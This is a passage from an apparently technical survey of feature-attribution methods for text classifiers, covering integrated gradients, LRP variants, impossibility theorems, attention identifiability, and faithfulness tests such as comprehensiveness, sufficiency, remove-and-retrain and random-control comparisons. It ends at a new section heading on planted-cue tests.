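Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms. It is a path method, meaning that it adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. According to an older theorem from economics, only path methods always satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance together. Among methods that use a single path, only integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, also satisfies symmetry. But Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy all six axioms too, so the axioms don't determine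 which of the two methods divides the credit correctly in the auction example.

A method can satisfy most of the axioms and still produce useless highlights. For example, one that divided the difference between the text's score and the baseline's score equally among all the words would satisfy every axiom in the table except dummy. Conversely, leave-one-out violates completeness, although each of its values is exactly the effect of removing one word.

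### One function, two explanations

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because of the chain rule. If two networks compute the same function, the slope of the output with respect to an input is the same in both, whatever intermediate steps they use. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replace slopes with shares that they pass back from step to step, and the chain rule does not generally hold for these shares.

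*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates the problem with two small networks:

max(0, max(0, *a*) − 1 − max(0, *b*))

max(0, max(0, *a* − 1) − max(0, *b*))

Two networks return the same output for every *a* and *b*. With *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to *a* and −0.5 to *b* in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same values in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, because the second subtracts a constant at an earlier step than the first. This example uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list that rule as implementation invariant.

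You and colleagues found a similar flaw in AttnLRP's rule for the multiplications inside attention, which splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. They used the same product as in their leave-one-out example, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ = 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network might compute it in either of two ways:

- As (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃, the last step multiplies 6 by 4. Half of the 24 points of relevance, 12, go to *x*₃ and 12 go to the product *x*₁*x*₂, which passes 6 to *x*₁ and 6 to *x*₂.
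- As *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃), the last step multiplies 2 by 12. Now *x*₁ gets 12, and *x*₂ and *x*₃ get 6 each.

The table compares these results with those of methods that depend only on the function, using a baseline of zeros.

| Method | *x*₁ = 2 | *x*₂ = 3 | *x*₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance propagation, *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
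| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient x input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Moving the brackets doubles the relevance of one input and halves that of another, although the function stays the same. Both versions satisfy completeness, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

Two networks may reach the same output by different reasoning, and a faithful explanation should reflect that, so one could defend a method that distinguishes between implementations. But the order in which a computer multiplies three numbers is hardly a difference in reasoning, and a reader of the heat-map could not know that it mattered.

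To see whether the flaw appears in a trained network, You and colleagues built two versions of a small attention network that recognised handwritten digits. The network had no softmax, so it could multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same result. The two versions shared weights and computed the same function, but their AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79. Their integrated-gradients maps were identical but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance did not make them a good guide to the effect of removing a pixel. Ordinary transformers apply softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this regrouping. You and colleagues only suggest that other regroupings might cause similar differences in those models.

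### Two propagation rules in BERT

The same study compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, in two ordinary BERT classifiers, one for sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and one for full reviews (IMDB). The researchers removed one token at a time by blocking attention to it, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and calculated how well each method's attributions correlated with those changes. They also deleted tokens in order of importance. The deletion score in the table is higher if the logit falls quickly when the highest-ranked tokens are deleted first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are deleted first.

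| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP tracked leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on single sentences, but hardly better on full reviews. In deletion tests, AttnLRP scored better only on SST, and only slightly, while CP-LRP scored better on IMDB. You and colleagues nevertheless describe AttnLRP's advantage in these tests as general.

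You and colleagues attribute CP-LRP's closer agreement to the softmax step, which AttnLRP approximates with a straight line. When several attention logits are large but similar, the slope at that point is a poor guide to the effect of removing one of the tokens. Switching to CP-LRP's rule in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the SST correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching in all twelve. The softmax explanation fits IMDB's longer texts less well. There, using the rule in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while using it in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

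Agreement with leave-one-out is also an imperfect measure of quality. On IMDB, leave-one-out's deletion score was about half that of the two propagation rules, perhaps because long reviews contain more redundant words. Some of the correlations may also have been pulled towards zero because You and colleagues scaled each map to sum to 1, which reverses every sign in a map with a negative total.

### Why an attribution may not answer a what-if question

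People often use attributions to predict what would happen if part of the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing at this. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the table of axioms. It means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

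The theorem concerns a user who has only the attributions and wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within some range around its current value, for example whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test with two success rates, one for models where the first answer is right and one for models where the second is. Each rate is the worst over all the models in its group. They prove that with a complete and linear method, the two rates can never add up to more than 1, so no rule for reading the attributions achieves a higher total than tossing a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or always giving the first answer (1 and 0).

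The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take any value in the range, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside it. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

Three invented models, each with a single feature, illustrate the proof. The feature's current value is 1, the range of interest is 0.8 to 1.2, and the baseline is 0.

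| Model | Output between 0.8 and 1.2 | Output at 1 | Output at 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Falls from 1.2 to 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Rises from 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a model has one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Models A and B get the same attribution, but a small increase in the feature moves their outputs in opposite directions. Models A and C behave identically throughout the range but get different attributions because their outputs differ at the distant baseline. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since a model can ignore all but one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour within the range and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. A positive attribution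 therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature would have no effect.

The plain gradient satisfies neither completeness nor sensitivity. However, over a small enough range around the input, it always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input.

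For text scorers, the theorem is most relevant to rewording. A student may want to know whether replacing "big" with "substantial" would raise an essay's grade. Integrated gradients compares "big" with a baseline such as a vector of zeros, and the result does not determine the score with "substantial" in its place. Words are discrete rather than continuous, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for features with more than a few distinct values.

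If the user asks what happens when a word is deleted, meaning replaced by the baseline, then the baseline lies inside the range of interest, so the theorem does not apply. Attributions can still mislead because of interactions between words, as with the Shapley value of 0 for "good" in "not good".

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature affects the output within a range, the user can try *n* random values and see whether the output ever changes by more than a threshold *ε*. This test never raises a false alarm. If the output cannot change faster than *L* times the change in the input, and *δ* is the width of the range, it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

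1 − (1 − 2*ε* / *Lδ*)ⁿ

For example, with *L* = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five queries give a probability of about 0.92. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

Specific questions about text often take much less computation to answer. The student can run the scorer on the essay twice, once with "big" and once with "substantial" in its place, and compare the grades. The result applies only to that replacement in that essay, but it requires no assumption about the scorer. This method cannot answer a vague question such as "Which words matter?", because the question does not specify what should replace the words or which of them should change together.

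Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem describes what users still cannot learn from them. Sarpong and Commey therefore summarise it inaccurately as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A newer paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), comes closer to that summary by proving that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, which starts from the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different features.

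If "superb" and "masterpiece" nearly always occur in the same reviews, one training run may produce a scorer that relies on the first word and another run a scorer that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each scorer must then change between runs, because a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both instability and error is to leave the two words unranked. This limits what we can learn from a ranking about a task or a training method in general, but it does not prevent an accurate explanation of one particular scorer.

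### Attention weights that the output does not determine

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that for long enough texts, some other weights leave the output exactly unchanged. If there are more tokens than entries in a value vector, some value vectors are combinations of others, and weight can move between them without changing the head's weighted sum.

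The simplest case uses values with a single entry. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3.

| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2 |

A heat-map would highlight the middle token in the first and third cases and the outer two in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number in all three. In the standard version of BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, so for a text of 128 tokens there are at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change while still adding up to 1 and giving the same output. Softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, so the weights can normally move some distance in these directions without any of them becoming negative.

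Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In the example, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These values don't add up to 1, and in other cases some may be negative. In tests on Wikipedia passages, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less similar as text length increased. The large weights that BERT's middle layers give to the separator mostly disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator's vectors are short.

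Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out a gap in the argument. The alternative weights give the right output, but the head may be unable to produce them, because it computes its weights from queries and keys that also have only 64 entries. This is essentially Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection in mathematical form. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier and constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights for each of a sample of reviews, which had 66 to 128 tokens. The head could not have produced any of them. However, the tables were random and would almost always violate such a constraint, so the experiment doesn't show that no achievable alternatives exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more nearly unique than Brunner and colleagues' proof suggests, but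 still not guaranteed to be unique.

They also built a classifier with longer value vectors, whose weights remained unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Across ten classification tasks, its accuracy was generally similar to the ordinary version's or better. Unique weights would remove one objection to attention heat-maps, but a token with a unique weight could still barely affect the score.

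### Exact formulas for a small classifier

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier simple enough for them to write its explanations as formulas. It has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer. With a single head, the slope of the score *f* with respect to the embedding *eₜ* of token *t* is

∂*f*/∂*eₜ* = *αₜ* [*Wᵥ*ᵀ*w* + (*sₜ* − *s̄*) *Wₖ*ᵀ*q* / √*d*]

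Here *αₜ* is the token's attention weight, *Wᵥ* and *Wₖ* are the value and key matrices, *w* contains the final layer's weights, *q* is the classification marker's query, and *d* is the length of *q*. The number *sₜ* is the score that the final layer would give to the token's value vector alone, and *s̄* is the attention-weighted average of these scores.

The first term describes how the token's value changes when its embedding moves. The second describes how its attention weight changes, which matters only if the token's value would score differently from the average. If every token's value scored the same as the average, the length of the gradient would be proportional to the attention weight. This built-in link also partly explains the high correlations in Jain and Wallace's simplest networks. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold in deeper models.

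They also derived an approximate formula for LIME on long texts without repeated words. A word's LIME value is about

1.5 × (*αₜsₜ* − contribution of an unknown-word token at the same position)

The earlier example of "superb", "drags" and a full stop is too short for the approximation to be accurate, but it illustrates what the formula measures. The three tokens' weighted contributions were 1.2, −0.9 and 0.12. If an unknown-word token would contribute 0.12 at each position, the formula gives scores of 1.62, −1.53 and 0. The full stop has the largest attention weight but scores 0 because it contributes the same amount as the token that replaces it.

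Both formulas include the value vectors and the final layer, which a raw attention map omits. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods can be more informative than attention weights alone. The argument is convincing for this classifier, but it also supports corrected forms of attention, because multiplying a weight by its gradient gives *αₜsₜ*, the main term in the LIME formula. The classifier lacks the residual connections, non-linear units and stacked layers of a real transformer, and Lopardo and colleagues expect approximation errors to accumulate across layers.

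### From worst cases to trained scorers

Most of these results prove that a failure is possible but don't show how common it is. The theorem on complete and linear methods requires a test to succeed for every model in a large class, so the test fails if there is a single pair of counterexample models. Training may rarely produce such models.

Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution and an input of 1. For suitable baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. Such disagreements are therefore common even in this simple family, although its members are random polynomials rather than trained models.

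They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method performed close to guessing on the three image datasets.

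None of the datasets contained text. Single pixels rarely matter much to an image classifier, whereas one word can reverse the meaning of a review, so the image results may understate how well the methods work on text scorers. But text scorers are much larger than the small networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained on tabular data, where the simpler methods did best. The theorems cannot determine how often a trained scorer's highlights are misleading, so this has to be measured on the scorer itself.

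## Tests that remove the highlighted words

Two attribution methods often highlight different words in the same text, and a user has no obvious way to tell which set of highlights is right. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared five methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two estimates of Shapley values. They used each method to rank the words in 500 texts from each of five datasets, then calculated Kendall's τ between the rankings. Excluding pairs of closely related methods, τ averaged 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods put only about 56% of word pairs in the same order. On sentences from film reviews, τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent network but only 0.05 for DistilBERT.

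Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found similar disagreement between methods applied to a recurrent network that sorts news by topic. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every later word down a place. But even the plain gradient and gradient x input, which use the same slopes, shared 61% of their top 11 words regardless of rank.

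Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements between explanations. In a separate survey, people compared pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86% of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong. Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings can be equally faithful, so a low correlation with another method is not evidence against an attribution. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) makes the same objection to the correlations that Jain and Wallace used against attention. If the established methods don't correlate with one another, there is little reason to expect attention to correlate with them. Researchers therefore turned to tests that compare each attribution with the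 scorer's behaviour, usually by removing the highlighted words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, set out the two most widely used measures:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(the highlighted words alone)

For a classifier, *f* is the probability of the class it predicts for the full text. A good set of highlights has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words lowers the probability, and low sufficiency, because those words alone give nearly the original probability.

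Suppose a scorer gives "The film is superb and enjoyable" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The table compares three sets of highlighted words, using invented probabilities.

| Highlighted | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "enjoyable" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "superb" | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
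| "film", "is" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Highlighting only "superb" gives almost perfect sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because "enjoyable" still supports the prediction after "superb" is removed. Using both measures therefore exposes redundant words that the highlights miss.

The formulas also work for a scorer that returns a grade, but only if the highlighted words all change the grade in the same direction. If one adds half a point and another subtracts half a point, removing both may leave the grade unchanged. Comprehensiveness is then zero, although both highlights are correct.

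Most methods give every word a number rather than selecting a few words, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens and average the results. They compare each method with random numbers, because the size of the measures varies with the network. The table shows their results for networks built on BERT. The sentence-pair task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

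| Source of the ranking | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Attention | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

LIME did best on all four measures. On sentence pairs, the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did. Part of LIME's lead may come from the design of the test, because LIME chooses its numbers to predict how the network scores texts with missing words.

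*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) made a larger comparison, testing nine variants of six methods on three tasks and three types of network, including BERT. It replaced tokens with mask tokens, 10% at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the network's performance fell. Gradient methods did best in this test and in an overall score that averaged faithfulness with four other properties, such as agreement with human highlights. Occlusion was among the weakest in the overall score.

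The overall score depended heavily on how the researchers reduced each token's gradient vector to a single value. For BERT on sentence pairs, gradient x input scored 0.80 when they used the vector's length and 0.36 when they used the mean of its entries, while LIME scored 0.81. Zaman and Belinkov later found a similar gap in their cross-lingual test. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging hundreds of entries smooths away the differences between tokens.

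Gradients lost their lead over LIME in a 2022 test by Zhou and Shah, who deleted words instead of masking them. On sentences from film reviews, using a network related to BERT, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.68, compared with 0.33 for the length of the gradient. The networks and measures also differed between the tests, so the change can't be attributed to deletion alone, but a ranking of methods from one removal test need not apply to another.

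### Confidence in broken texts

Like occlusion, both measures give the network out-of-distribution input, so the probability may fall because the text is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing. Networks also sometimes stay confident when almost no words are left.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient x input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One of their networks read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Shortening the question to "did" left the answer unchanged and raised the network's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. As a highlight, "did" therefore has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 for a highlight that leaves the confidence unchanged.

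Across the dataset, the shortest questions that left the model's answer unchanged averaged 2.3 words. People answering the shortened questions had an F1 score of 32, compared with 81 on the originals. Feng and colleagues also showed people a shortened question beside one of the same length with words removed at random. People preferred the first only about half the time.

Some of this confidence may be justified. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question, so the network still had the whole paragraph and may have picked the most likely answer regardless of the question. In that case, the result correctly shows that the network barely used the question's wording. In a second example that supports this reading, the question asked where the Broncos practised, and "Broncos" had the lowest attribution of any word, although the paragraph described two teams. Removing the name left the answer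 and the confidence almost unchanged. Feng and colleagues call this a failure of the network, not the attribution.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" attributes networks' confidence on shortened texts to ordinary training, which never teaches them to be unsure about meaningless input. The researchers trained the networks further to give uncertain outputs for these texts. The shortest question that still produced the original answer then grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on complete questions hardly changed. On sentence pairs, the average shortest input grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

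The experiments also showed that highlights can change abruptly as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out value at one step and the lowest after the least important word was removed. A ranking computed on the full text may therefore be out of date after the first few removals.

Hase and colleagues object that a network's response to unfamiliar gaps depends partly on its starting weights, and they apply this objection to these measures too. If so, two equally accurate networks that have learned to use the same words could still give the same highlights different comprehensiveness scores.

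### Retraining on the reduced texts

One remedy is to train a new network on texts with the words already missing, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues proposed this test, called remove-and-retrain, for image classifiers in 2019. For text, it works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test text.
2. Remove the highest-ranked 10% of the words from each text.
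3. Train a new network on the reduced training texts and measure its accuracy on the reduced test texts.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those for randomly removed words.

If the attributions are good, removing the highlighted words should reduce accuracy faster than removing random words. Neely and colleagues report that the gradient-based methods in Hooker and colleagues' study did no better than random rankings.

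Redundant words can also make this test unreliable. Suppose every positive review contains both "great" and "superb", and the original network uses only "great". A faithful attribution ranks "great" first, but a network retrained without "great" can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) therefore recomputes the attributions after each round of removal and retraining. In the example, the second round removes "superb", and accuracy falls. However, the test now evaluates a series of heat-maps, each for a different network, rather than a single heat-map.

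Retraining also changes the test so that it measures how much information about the correct label the highlighted words hold that the rest of the text lacks. This may have little to do with the original scorer. In the earlier example of a scorer that rates reviews by their commas, a new network trained without the commas could learn the sentiment words and be just as accurate. The faithful heat-map would then do no better than a random one.

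Hase and colleagues note that remove-and-retrain evaluates large sets of explanations at once and cannot check the explanation of a single grade. It also takes a lot of computation. Testing five methods at nine levels of removal requires 45 training runs, or more if the researchers repeat them with different random starting weights.

A variant that needs less computation trains the scorer to handle missing words from the start. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this with mask tokens, so the test can use the same network as the task instead of switching to another. The procedure masks the highest-ranked 10% of the tokens, recomputes the attributions on the masked text and repeats this until every token is masked. At each step, it also checks whether the masked text still resembles the training data. An attribution method counts as faithful only if masking the tokens it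 ranks highest lowers performance more than masking random tokens. The test works only for scorers trained this way.

### Searching for the best score

Another weakness of comprehensiveness and sufficiency is that anyone who can run the scorer can search directly for the highlights that do best on them. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search that maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of removed words. The search first tried every word as the most important one and kept the 100 best candidates. It then extended each candidate with every possible second word, kept the 100 best again, and continued until all words had a rank.

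| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took slightly less time than LIME. A version that kept only one candidate was more than ten times as fast as LIME and still reached 0.717 and 0.020. Hase and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which every method could run the network the same number of times. Of the methods they tested, which included LIME and integrated gradients, only their own search consistently beat a random search for good highlights.

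Some other measures require no search. One counts how often removing the top word changes the predicted class, and another correlates the attributions with the effects of removing single words. Leave-one-out gets the best possible result on both because its attributions are those effects. Even so, removing its top word changed the class in only 26% of Zhou and Shah's sentences.

Zhou and Shah conclude that if these measures define a good explanation, people should use the search and drop the other methods. But under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, so the search might find words that matter only in a few odd fragments, much as Feng and colleagues ended up with "did". Zhou and Shah tested for this by adding random noise to the rankings. If the search had exploited such accidents, its results should have dropped sharply, but they fell only slightly faster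 than those of other methods and stayed ahead. The search also did well on related measures that it had not optimised.

This evidence is reassuring for one sentiment classifier, but the test is still circular. A classifier's accuracy is informative because the classifier makes its predictions without access to the correct labels of the test texts. A removal test has no withheld answers to compare against, so an attribution method may score well only because it resembles the test.

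The measures can also be badly designed. One measure that Zhou and Shah examined checks how steadily the score rises as words are added to an empty text, from the least to the most important. Random rankings did best on this measure, probably because a good ranking hardly changes the score until the last few words are added, whereas a random order raises it gradually.

### Removing words by chance

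Some researchers tried to make removal gentler by leaving it partly to chance. In "soft" removal, each attribution is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of keeping the token, and zeros replace the embeddings of the other tokens. For a language model, the test compares the probabilities of the next token before and after the change. If *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities and *D₀* is the distance when zeros replace every embedding, then

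soft sufficiency = max(0, *D₀* − *D*) / *D₀*

In this version, higher values are better.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, published in January 2026, notes that the result depends on the average size of the attributions. A method that gives every word a large number keeps more of the text, which tends to preserve the output better. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089.

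The correction raises all the attributions of a text to the same power *α*, chosen so that their average equals a target *π*. Suppose two methods produce these attributions for a text of four words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Both methods rank the words identically, but method B keeps more of them. With a target of *π* = 0.5, the correction takes the square root of method A's attributions. This makes them equal to method B's, so both methods get the same result. The full test repeats this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarises the results as the area under a curve.

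With the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. On Llama, they scored 0.43, while most gradient methods scored about 0.50. However, the methods generally beat random attributions only when at least half of the text remained. Corrected comprehensiveness separates the methods less clearly. Attention scored slightly below random attributions on Llama, and random attributions scored best on short film reviews with Mistral.

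The paper also introduces its own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On Llama, that lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without that dataset, attention and DeepLIFT would both have had higher averages. The correction also does not remove the out-of-distribution problem, as the paper acknowledges, because a text with some of its embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything in the training data.

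### Random word sets as controls

In *ICE* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty compare each set of highlighted words with random sets of the same size. They alter the text in the same way for both, so the general effect of unfamiliar input should largely cancel out. They also repeat the test with a second kind of alteration to see whether the result changes.

The test keeps the highest-ranked 20% of the tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives:

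retention = [*f*(highlighted words) − *f*(empty text)] / [*f*(full text) − *f*(empty text)]

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", which get 0.72 when all other words are deleted. The highlighted words therefore keep 0.22 of the 0.28 difference between the full and empty texts, a retention of 0.79. The test then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of words. If the highlighted words have a higher retention than 46 of those sets, the win rate is 92%. Highlights no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

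The second alteration, called infill, replaces the words that aren't highlighted with passages from other texts in the dataset instead of deleting them. The text keeps its normal length, and a filter excludes words that directly indicate a label. The highlighted words must now produce the same prediction when surrounded by unrelated words, some of which may express sentiment themselves. In the example, the win rate falls to 44%.

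Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used up to 500 texts for each of four English tasks: sentiment in short film reviews, sentiment in full film reviews, relations between sentence pairs (the e-SNLI dataset) and news topics. The table shows some of the win rates.

| Model and attribution | Task | Deletion | Infill |
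|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, attention | Sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, gradient | Sentence pairs | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, attention | Full film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, attention | Sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, attention | Full film reviews | 44.0% | 38.3% |

For Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks slightly better than the gradient with deletion, but with infill attention falls below chance and the gradient does much better. For full film reviews, infill gives higher results than deletion for most models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves the text badly damaged.

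The gap of 44 points is an extreme case. Attention had a higher win rate under deletion than under infill in 67% of the 21 combinations of model and shorter-text task, but the median gap was only 1.7 points. Basu and Chakraborty suggest trusting a result more when deletion and infill give the same result, but their direct evidence for this rule is limited to a few clear cases. In four of these, the gradient highlighted words such as "a" in short film reviews and lost to every random set of words under both alterations.

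With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, 14 for gradients and 4 for attention. Basu and Chakraborty's label for these highlights, "anti-faithful" (worse than random), is too strong for many of them. Nine of the 18 were within five points of 50%, and the published confidence intervals extend about two to six points either way. The clearest failure was the gradient for GPT-2 on sentence pairs, with a win rate of 29.5%.

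The results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the number of tokens the test keeps. The gradient's win rate for GPT-2 on sentence pairs was 15%, 24% and 69% with three wordings of the same request. GPT-2 chose the correct label out of three only 31 to 34% of the time, no better than guessing, so there was little real judgment to explain. For German texts, attention on GPT-2 won 47% of comparisons when the test kept 10% of the tokens and 67% when it kept half.

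Random controls do not remove every effect of unfamiliar input. Two adjectives on their own may resemble the model's training text more than two random function words do, and this difference would improve the highlights' score on the test. ICE also measures only a form of sufficiency, so a method can score well while missing other words that support the prediction.

For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty checked whether highlights that matched human ones more closely also had higher win rates on sentence pairs. For both attention and gradients, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. This fits Atanasova and colleagues' finding that high faithfulness and high agreement with people do not necessarily go together. But the correlations are across texts within one task, so they don't show whether a method that matches people better on average is also more faithful on average.

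## Tests with a planted cue

In a planted-cue test, the researcher inserts a made-up word into some of the training texts and lets it determine their labels. If checks then confirm that the trained network relies on the word, a faithful attribution should rank it first. Removal tests have no such known answer, because nobody knows in advance which words a scorer uses. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) used a similar design earlier in image recognition, with a dataset and models for which the relative importance of the features was known.

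### Three kinds of cue

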